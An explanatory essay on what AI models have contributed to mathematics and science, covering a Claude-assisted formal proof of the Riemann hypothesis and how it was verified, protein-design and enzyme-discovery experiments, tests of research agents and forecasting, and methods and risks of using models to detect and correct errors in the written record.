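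Alpöge chose the starting point, a method Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to find a new proof of a statement like Riemann's in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for instance, is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most ten solutions.

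Stepanov used derivatives to show that a zero repeats, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 12. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

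Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its central ideas as constructing objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, any whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so proving that such a number is smaller than 1,024 also proves that it is zero. The proof uses this conflict between divisibility and size to reach the bounds that the hypothesis requires.

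This account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The announcement came in the same week as Anthropic's stock market debut. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical interpretation of it. Mathematicians could, however, check the proof itself without relying on him.

### Four checks in a day

Mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of this importance, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified this one the next day. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The statement lists four conditions, each ruling out a different way a formal proof can mislead.

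The formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that means something else, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. The statement used here was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. It amounts to the claim that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge and Claude did not write it, so they could not have adapted it to what they were able to prove.

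The code also has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled the archive and got the same exported file.

The theorem at the end of the archive has to match the one in Mathlib. Lean's flexible syntax lets a file redefine basic ideas, such as the natural numbers, which can make a false claim look like a famous theorem. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, the user of one of these tools, comparator, supplies a file with the theorem but no proof, another with the proposed proof, and a list of the axioms the proof may use. The usual list has three axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice.

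Finally, every step has to be valid. Several programs checked the proof, including Lean's own kernel and others that outside developers wrote in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. All the programs worked on an exported list of logical steps, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

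Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks, compiling all 175,187 files, about 17.4 million lines in total. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted every file after he raised a computation limit for five of them. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and doesn't assume the hypothesis itself. He also confirmed that the archive contains proofs of five specified theorems, including some on the generalised hypothesis.

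So many separate programs are very unlikely to all miss the same mistake. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. Root.cz reports that by the start of December, critics had raised points about terminology and technique but had not documented any serious error.

### Shorter versions and a slower prize

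Much of the code was unnecessary, and Alpöge admitted on 24 November that it was "full of garbage". He had written in his note that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this was a joke and apologised. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions produced with Claude. The more readable one has about 300,000 lines and the compact one has 76,000, or 0.4 per cent of the original (Techno-Science, 2026). Both prove the same main results. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded. Models are well suited to shortening formal proofs because Lean can confirm after every change that the proof still works.

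Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write an explanation, which the code still does not provide. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and incomplete. Two other accounts are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long, but AI contributed heavily to both, and nobody has fully reviewed them. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to more functions. Its formal proof compiles but assumes three additional theorems, and mathematicians still have to check that its versions of those theorems match the published ones.

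The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, who called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but told the BBC in early December that the institute had drawn up its rules "in a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, only people can receive the money, and the rules don't cover how to treat proofs developed with AI. An archive of code does not count as publication, so the wait has probably not started.

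Mathematicians also disagree about what credit Alpöge deserves. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

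### Did the models only recombine known methods?

All three results on Millennium Prize problems clearly build on earlier human work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the Yang–Mills proof extends Balaban's programme, and the Riemann proof starts from Stepanov's work.

However, many human discoveries also combine known ideas. Balaban's papers had been available for decades, but no one had completed the work. The Riemann proof required a replacement for derivatives, and no earlier paper contained a chain of transformations that provided one. If recombination means assembling known ideas, these results show that it can produce much more than many people expected.

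The objection is more useful as a prediction. If models depend on methods that people have already developed, they should do well on problems like Yang–Mills existence and badly on problems like the mass gap, where Witten sees nothing to build on. A model's proof of the mass gap would therefore be stronger evidence of original thinking than completing another existing research programme.

### Selection, expert help and private models

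The companies choose which results to announce. Hiding failed drug trials can make a useless drug look effective, because some trials succeed by chance, but a correct proof is correct however many attempts failed before it. The reliability of the announced proofs depends on how often reviewers accept wrong ones. If a model writes 1,000 flawed proofs and reviewers miss the flaw in 1 per cent of them, they will accept ten false results. OpenAI's error on problem 2 of First Proof shows that human reviewers can accept a flawed proof.

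Lean would almost certainly catch such a flaw. But for the ten results in August, the model translated its own arguments into Lean, so experts still need to check that each formal theorem matches the manuscript. The Riemann proof is more secure in this respect because its statement came from Mathlib.

Reporting only the successes makes it impossible to estimate how reliable the models are. Ten solutions from 20 problems would suggest a much more reliable model than ten from 2,000, even if the proofs were identical. A mathematician who wants to know whether a model will help with a particular problem also needs to know how many problems it failed to solve.

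Expert help probably mattered more for some results than for others. OpenAI describes the arguments in its ten results as the model's own, and the company found the unit distance disproof during an evaluation. Alpöge, however, had been preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he chose the approach and worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He does not yet understand some of the steps, so he could hardly have dictated them, and Claude must have contributed more than calculation. But a less knowledgeable user might never have led Claude to the setting in which those steps were useful. To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to give the same model to people with different levels of expertise, and also let it work alone.

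Outside researchers can't run that comparison, because every result here came from a model its developer had not released. They can recheck the proofs, but they can't confirm the developers' accounts of how many attempts a solution took, what the prompts contained or which unpublished work the model had seen. Releasing the models later would only partly solve this, because the proofs are now public and any model trained on them could repeat them from memory. A fair test of a released model would need problems whose solutions are unpublished, as in First Proof, with the number of attempts and the amount of human help fixed in advance.

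## What have models discovered where no program can check the answer?

Lean can check a long proof in minutes, but checking whether a newly designed protein works takes weeks, because someone has to make it and test it in a laboratory. Experiments in most sciences are similarly slow and expensive, and some give no clear answer. If the answer isn't in anything people have written, a model can only suggest where to look.

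An empirical discovery usually involves proposing a hypothesis, choosing an experiment that could disprove it, running the experiment and interpreting the result. When a company announces that its model has made a discovery, the model has often done only some of these steps.

### Designing proteins for a laboratory to test

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude could design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. Two models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, had 24 or 48 hours to produce 30 designs per target. Anthropic's staff gave them a first prompt of about 30,000 tokens, which contained extensive advice on protein design, and no scientific guidance after that. The models could also search the internet and run specialist programs that design proteins and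 predict their shapes.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) attached to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic says the typical success rate is 10 to 15 per cent. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 40 per cent of its designs for a protein called RBX1 succeeded, compared with 3.7 per cent of the designs people had entered in a competition.

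The proteins were new, since Anthropic required the models to check that each design was original. The models used an existing method, combining publicly available programs that specialists already use. Such programs learn from measured protein structures, so the results depended on laboratory data as well as human text.

The tests also showed that biology can be unpredictable. None of the 90 designs for a protein called MBP had a confirmed effect, although one gave a weak but reproducible signal. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and stuck to other things, which made the measurements inconclusive. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, but the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

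The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic reported these results itself. The outside laboratories make the measurements more credible, but Anthropic chose the targets and the comparisons. Anthropic plans further tests to confirm the success rates. A protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine.

The models designed their proteins without seeing any laboratory results. Adaptyv Bio argues that AI in biology will need to interact with the physical world instead of relying on a fixed dataset. It proposes a cycle in which a model sends designs to an automated laboratory and learns from the measurements. Adaptyv Bio would profit from such a cycle, but its argument is sound, because a measurement can give a model information that none of its sources contain.

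### Choosing a check and reading the result

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 the raw nuclear magnetic resonance data from a routine quality check on a chemical compound. This technique produces a peak for each hydrogen atom, or group of equivalent hydrogen atoms, in a molecule. Claude suspected that four broad peaks came from hydrogen attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It proposed adding heavy water, which replaces such hydrogen atoms and makes their peaks shrink or disappear.

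The laboratory had independently run the same test. When Claude received the results, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Its corrected conclusion matched the laboratory operator's.

Claude had therefore chosen an experiment and interpreted the result, which takes different skills from designing a molecule. But heavy water is the standard textbook check in this situation. The example shows that a model can apply known methods to new data, but not that it can devise an experiment for a question that has no standard check.

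### A search through viral DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all at Anthropic, describes a search for systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search large DNA databases with programs that sort genes by features chosen in advance. The researchers explain that these programs miss anything unusual that falls outside those features. Human experts can notice such anomalies, but they can't read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether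 a language model could do this part of an expert's work.

About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They found more than 200,000 genes for possible reverse transcriptases, narrowed these down to about 3,500 candidate systems and picked 20 for closer study. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that this work would have taken an expert weeks or months.

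SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the prompt suggested looking for undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme's gene but did not mention repeated DNA. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed a short sequence recurring at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the distances between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the researchers.

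The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. In CRISPR, the cell copies an array of repeats and the DNA between them into short pieces of RNA, which guide a protein to matching DNA. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner protein of unknown function and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. The gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and ART has none of the genes for CRISPR's proteins.

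Parts of the system were already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring region that does not code for a protein. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic says the new finding is that the repeats and the partner protein are parts of one system.

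People carried out the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two tests of whether cells copy the array into RNA. One used data that other researchers published in 2022 on bacteria infected with a phage called SA1. In the other, Anthropic's scientists put the array into *E. coli*. Short RNAs from the array appeared in both tests. In the SA1 data, they made up to 8 per cent of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA 15 minutes after infection.

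This shows that the array is active, but not what it does. Nobody has shown that the enzyme works or that it uses the short RNAs. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the finding as preliminary. Claude noticed a pattern and proposed that it mattered, but the hypothesis that ART works like CRISPR is untested.

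### The dispute over who found it

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said Anthropic's finding matched their work.

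In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 infection data to identify the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

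Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations. All of this could be true even if Mestre's group had found the system first. In that case, Claude's finding would be new to the published literature but not a discovery in the strict sense, because Mestre's group already knew about the system. Claude could still have found it independently.

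The evidence for independence is strongest for when the agent noticed the repeats. The transcripts show it reading the DNA directly, and Yoon and colleagues link its reaction to internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A model with such signals could see the pattern without having read about ART.

The transcripts show less about why the supervising agent chose that stretch of DNA. If Mestre's drafts were in the training data, they could have made this family of enzymes seem more promising without leaving a trace in the transcript. There is no public evidence that this happened, but outside researchers would need Anthropic's training records to rule it out.

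Coincidence is also plausible, because both groups worked with public data, and anyone who examined the right sequences may have been able to find the pattern. Amodei said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system.

### Research questions without a known answer

In the enzyme search, Claude had a clear goal and a large database to work with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on vaguer problems using "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the main research question of a good paper that has not yet been published, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. As in First Proof, the agent can't copy the answer from the literature, and the graders know the problem better than ordinary reviewers.

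The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

The agents could run their experiments on computers, so slow laboratory work can't explain this failure. The difficulty was in other parts of research. For example, an agent may write code that works perfectly for an experiment that doesn't answer the question. In the protein tests, by contrast, the goal was clear and specialist programs could estimate which designs were promising.

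Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The authors also knew their own solutions and may have undervalued a different approach. A useful comparison would be another group of human researchers given the same question and six days, since they might also have made little progress.

### Forecasts that events can score

Forecasting avoids some of these problems because later events supply the score. A question such as "Will this drug receive approval by June?" has no answer when a model makes its forecast, but anyone can score the forecast once June is over. A common measure is the Brier score,

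score = (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one who says 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.25. Honest probabilities therefore get the best score on average, and a model trained on this score has a reason to disagree with experts when they are usually wrong.

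Developers can train models on questions about past events without waiting for new ones, but only if the model has not been exposed to the outcomes. Its training text must end before each event, and any search tool must exclude later articles. Even a news story published before a court ruling, for example, may have a headline that was later updated with the result.

Single outcomes are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. If the correct probability for every question is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent has an expected lead of only 0.01 points per question over one who says 60 per cent. The average lead would take about 340 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. Related questions provide less evidence, because one election result may settle dozens of them.

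A model can also forecast well without discovering anything. For example, it could use the size of drug companies to predict which drugs will be approved, without learning anything about how the drugs work. Forecasts would be evidence of scientific insight only if the questions concerned results that are hard to predict without understanding their cause.

### Training a model on the past

Another test applies the same idea to the history of science. As in the Kepler's law example, researchers would train a model only on text written before a certain date, then ask it about later discoveries. They could check its answers against the historical record instead of waiting for new experiments.

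Researchers would need to choose the questions as carefully as the training text, because a question can give away its answer. They could use lists of open problems that scientists published at the time. They would also have to count the model's wrong hypotheses.

If the model trained on old text failed, the failure would be hard to interpret, because less text survives from earlier periods and a model trained on it would be weaker. A second model, trained on the same amount of text from all periods, would provide a comparison. If the second model couldn't understand the discovery even though its training text described it, the first model's failure would be little evidence of the limits of learning from old text.

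If a discovery depended on an observation nobody had yet made, such as the 1956 count of human chromosomes, the fair test is whether the model can propose the right experiment. The later result is then evidence that the experiment was worth doing.

A version of this test could help with the enzyme dispute. Researchers could give the same database and prompt to models from other developers that had never received Mestre's drafts. These models would need training data from before Anthropic's announcement and no internet access during the test. If several picked out the same repeats, the drafts would not have been necessary. If none did, the reason might be the drafts or that Mythos 5 was better at the task.

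## Can models find and correct errors in human knowledge?

A model can sometimes find errors in what people have written by comparing texts. Suppose one article says a railway station opened in 1848 and another says 1849. Few people would read both, but a model trained on most of the public record has learned from both, and perhaps from newspapers of the period. It could in principle detect the conflict and work out which date is right. Developers could then train the next model on the corrected text.

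Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested that models could improve by checking their own beliefs for consistency. In 2025, Elon Musk announced a more ambitious plan for his company xAI to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge with its model Grok and then retrain Grok on the result.

Such a plan could work in principle because a pretrained model learns how often people write each answer. If every text from 1955 had given humans 46 chromosomes instead of 48, a model trained on those texts would have answered 46. But whoever rewrote the texts would first have had to know that 46 was right. Noticing a conflict, settling it and replacing the text are separate tasks, and a model may be good at one but not the others.

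### Training a model on what its statements imply

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) turned consistency checking into a training method. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Ordinary training makes a model more likely to produce the statements in its training text, but not necessarily their consequences.

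The method starts with a "seed" statement, which the model can write itself. The model then writes some statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed. The next step is to label every statement true or false. Each possible set of labels gets a score,

score = c × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability the model gives to one of the labels, and c is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 if they are not. Labels are inconsistent if the seed is true but one of its implications is false, or if the seed and a statement contradicting it are both true. The method keeps the labels with the highest score and fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true. In the fact-checking experiments, the model also learned to mark the rejected statements as false.

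Suppose the seed is "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan", and the model assigns it a 60 per cent probability of being true. The model assigns 10 per cent to an implication, "Japan had no emperor in 1950", and 90 per cent to a contradicting statement, "Hirohito became emperor of Japan after Meiji's death". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradicting statement false, which gives a score of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the seed is false, the implication can be false and the contradicting statement true, which gives a score of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The second score is higher, so the method rejects the seed, which would have been accepted based on its 60 per cent probability alone.

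Akyürek and colleagues tested this on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other things, using Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The model wrote 93 different seeds and received no correct labels beyond four examples in its prompt:

| Method | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on the seeds alone | 80.0% |
| Training on seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
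| Full method | 83.5% |

Training on the seeds alone produced 8.3 of the 11.8 points gained. Results varied by several points between runs, and the remaining 3.5 points were not statistically significant. But the consistency step seems to matter once the model adds implications and contradictions, since accuracy was six points lower without it.

The researchers also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. After training, the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent, and the share in which it labelled both correctly rose from 36.8 to 49.6 per cent. But the reported accuracies imply that the share in which it rejected both also rose, from about 18 to 28 per cent. The model therefore accepted contradictory claims less often partly because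 it had become more sceptical in general.

The method was more clearly useful for spreading a correction to related facts. If a country gets a new prime minister, for example, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse changes too. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten invented changes of this kind, Llama 2 correctly answered only 0.7 per cent of questions about their consequences. With the best version of deductive closure training, it correctly answered 41.7 per cent. The gain was smaller with a thousand changes, where the figures were 4.1 and 15.4 per cent.

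### Consistent statements can all be wrong

Consistency alone can't show which side of a contradiction is true. A model trained in 1955 might have given a probability of 95 per cent to the seed "Human body cells have 48 chromosomes", 90 per cent to its implication "Human sperm cells have 24", and 5 per cent to the contradicting statement "Human body cells have 23 pairs". Labels that accept the seed and its implication and reject the contradicting statement would score 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.81. The best labels that reject the seed would score 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.04. The method would then train the model to believe that body cells have 48 chromosomes and sperm cells have 24, which are both wrong.

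Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method makes a correct answer more probable under two conditions. The model must answer the related seed questions correctly with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply its average probability of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p\*. If p\* is 80 per cent and the model answers the new question correctly 40 per cent of the time, a correct seed answer must raise this to at least 50 per cent. Where people share a systematic error, the first condition is likely to fail, because the model is usually wrong about the related questions too.

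The method can also reject a true seed. Labelling a seed false allows any labels for the other statements, so an implication the model doubts counts against the seed, but one it believes doesn't count in its favour. Suppose the model considers a true seed 80 per cent likely, but gives ten of its implications a probability of 45 per cent each. The labels that accept the seed then score about half as much as the best labels that reject it. The model's slight doubts about the implications together outweigh its confidence in the seed, even though those doubts may all have the same cause.

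Settling a contradiction usually takes evidence about where each statement came from. If thirty web pages copied a station's opening date of 1848 from the same guidebook, they count as one source, and a newspaper report from the opening day could outweigh them all. In mathematics, a proof can settle the question, as when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Correcting the human chromosome count required researchers to prepare better cell samples and count again.

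### Looking for contradictions in Wikipedia

Errors in Wikipedia can affect both models and the tests used to evaluate them, because developers use its articles as training data and as a source of correct answers. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that uses language models to look for contradictions across Wikipedia, and WikiCollide, a dataset of inconsistencies in the English edition. Earlier research had mostly compared pairs of sentences or checked one document at a time.

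Checking a whole encyclopedia for contradictions is hard because the sentence that contradicts a claim could be in any article. A million sentences form about 500 billion pairs, too many for a language model to compare one by one, so a system has to search for the passages most likely to conflict.

Some of the conflicts a system finds between articles will not be errors. If one article says a station opened in 1848 and another says 1849, the station may have opened to goods trains in the first year and to passengers in the second. Both articles would then be right, but each should specify which opening it means. A system that correctly noticed the difference but replaced one date with the other would remove a true statement.

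### Finding known errors in scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models find errors in scientific papers. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The researchers included an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it without outside material. The models received each paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location.

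Two measures matter in such a test. Recall is the share of the real errors that a model finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. A model can get high recall by reporting an error in every paragraph, but its precision will then be very low. The results, averaged over eight runs, included:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Errors found in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
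| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found about 19 of the 91 errors while making roughly 315 error reports. A reader would have had to dismiss between three and four false reports per paper. The models expressed little confidence in their reports and rarely found the same errors again in repeated runs, so neither confidence nor repetition was an easy way to identify the correct reports.

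Performance depended heavily on the type of error. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4 per cent of the duplicated figures. Specialists in mathematics and materials science read the models' reports and found that the models made mistakes similar to those students make. For instance, a model might fail to follow a calculation when the paper left out steps, and some models lacked knowledge of a field's conventions.

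SPOT counts any report outside its list of 91 errors as false, so a model would score lower on precision for finding a mistake nobody had noticed, even though such a find would be the most useful thing it could do. Son and colleagues judged from their case studies that such finds were very unlikely. The problem will become more serious for tests like this as models get stronger, because people can only list errors that somebody has already found.

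The models in the table date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer systems do better on at least some errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Google's system on the part of SPOT that covers equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, a set of 29 errors in 26 papers. It concludes that calling a language model once per paper would have caught more than half of these errors before submission.

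The paper compares its results with a previous best of 21.1 per cent, but that is o3's recall on the whole of SPOT, including the duplicated figures it always missed. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found most of the errors when it had four attempts, so the real improvement is probably smaller. A language model judged whether each report mentioned the known error. A report could pass while also listing many errors that don't exist, so the result is little guide to how much work a reader would have to do. The retraction notices may also have been in recent models' training data.

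### Problems in a proof written without AI

In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to check an unpublished proof. On the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had worked for almost 12 years, without AI, on a proof of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months, and the two had planned to work on it for another year.

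Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that the draft was 940 pages long. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they had noticed in the proof with the help of various AI models. He gave no details and declined to say whether the overall strategy was sound.

Few human referees could have found problems in 940 pages of new mathematics in eight hours working alone, but the draft was openly unfinished. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. Off the Kuff's blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which Masullo said the paper was not fit for submission. In the same report, Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps.

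Without details of the problems, we cannot tell whether the models helped find a fatal flaw or only gaps that Masullo already knew about. On 29 November, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) still described the paper as incomplete, with gaps in its logic. We also cannot calculate the models' precision from this case, because people chose which of the models' objections to pass on to Vakil, and outsiders don't know how many they discarded.

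### Why a good detector can make the record worse

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if most of the claims it checks are true. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It flags 0.8 × 20 = 16 real errors and 0.05 × 980 = 49 correct claims, so only about a quarter of its 65 reports are right. In general,

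precision = w × r / (w × r + (1 − w) × f)

where w is the share of claims that are wrong, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of correct claims it flags. If only 2 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the precision of the same detector falls to about 3 per cent. The detector therefore does worst on the most reliable parts of the record, where there is least to correct.

A person who checks the 65 flagged claims can still find 16 of the 20 errors without reading all 1,000 claims. If a model instead rewrites every flagged claim without a check, it replaces 49 correct claims with wrong ones, even if it repairs all 16 errors. The record then contains 53 errors, made up of the 49 new ones and the 4 that the detector missed, compared with 20 before. If the detector still catches 16 of the 20 errors, automatic rewriting improves the record only if fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the correct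 claims are flagged.

A second check can change this result. Suppose a separate method, just as accurate and with mistakes unrelated to the first detector's, checks the 65 flagged claims. On average, it would flag about 13 of the 16 real errors and two or three of the 49 correct claims. Rewriting only the claims flagged twice would leave about 10 errors, half the original number. If the same model does both checks, it may repeat its mistakes, and the second check would then remove few false alarms. A newspaper archive, a program run or a new measurement is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

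The calculation treats all errors as equally important. A wrong date for a station matters less than a wrong dose for a medicine, so a developer might accept many false alarms in one field and almost none in another. The calculation also assumes that developers can measure recall and false alarms, which requires a sample of claims that people have independently established as true or false. For errors that nearly everyone shares, no such sample exists until someone has corrected them.

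### What a rewritten record could lose

A rewrite can destroy the evidence for a later correction. For example, a model told in 1950 to remove inconsistencies from the biological literature would probably have deleted Painter's remark that he could count only 46 chromosomes in his best cells, because the accepted number was 48. Anyone who later doubted that number would have had one less clue, and a model trained on the rewritten literature would never have seen the remark.

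Readers also need to know who made a claim, when and on what grounds. A statement that "the station opened in 1849" may come from the railway's own accounts or from a visitor who remembered the opening 40 years later. If a model merges the two accounts into one, neither readers nor later models can weigh them separately. Rewriting could also make a guess look like a fact by leaving out the original author's hedges.

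If everyone relied on the same rewritten record, its errors would be harder to notice. Suppose two encyclopedias are each wrong about 2 per cent of claims, independently. Both would be wrong about only 0.04 per cent of claims, so comparing them would expose nearly all their mistakes. If both took their facts from one rewritten corpus, they would share all its errors, and comparing them would reveal none of these. The rewriting model's mistakes would become systematic errors, which later models would learn just as they learned older human misconceptions. Repeated rewriting and retraining could also remove rare material, as in model collapse.

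Some disagreements are not errors. Historians may give different death tolls for a war because they disagree about which deaths to include, and people may disagree about whether a government's policy was just. The basic form of deductive closure training has to label every statement true or false. Akyürek and colleagues mention a possible version that would keep a probability for each statement, which suits unresolved factual questions better but can't settle disputes about values.

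Under a plan like Musk's, the company that trains the model would decide which positions count as errors to delete. Users of the model might not know that a question had been in dispute, because the text recording the other side would be gone. The company could mislead users this way unintentionally or deliberately. Akyürek and colleagues warn that their method could train a model to produce false statements that are logically consistent with one another, which would make the model more effective at spreading misinformation.

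Developers can avoid much of this damage by adding corrections to the record without deleting the originals. Each correction could list the disputed claim, the evidence against that claim, and the person or model that proposed the correction, so that others could reverse it. Developers could then train models on the original and the correction together. CLAIRE does something similar for Wikipedia readers. Its browser extension shows them possible inconsistencies on a page, and they can check the sources before anyone changes the text.

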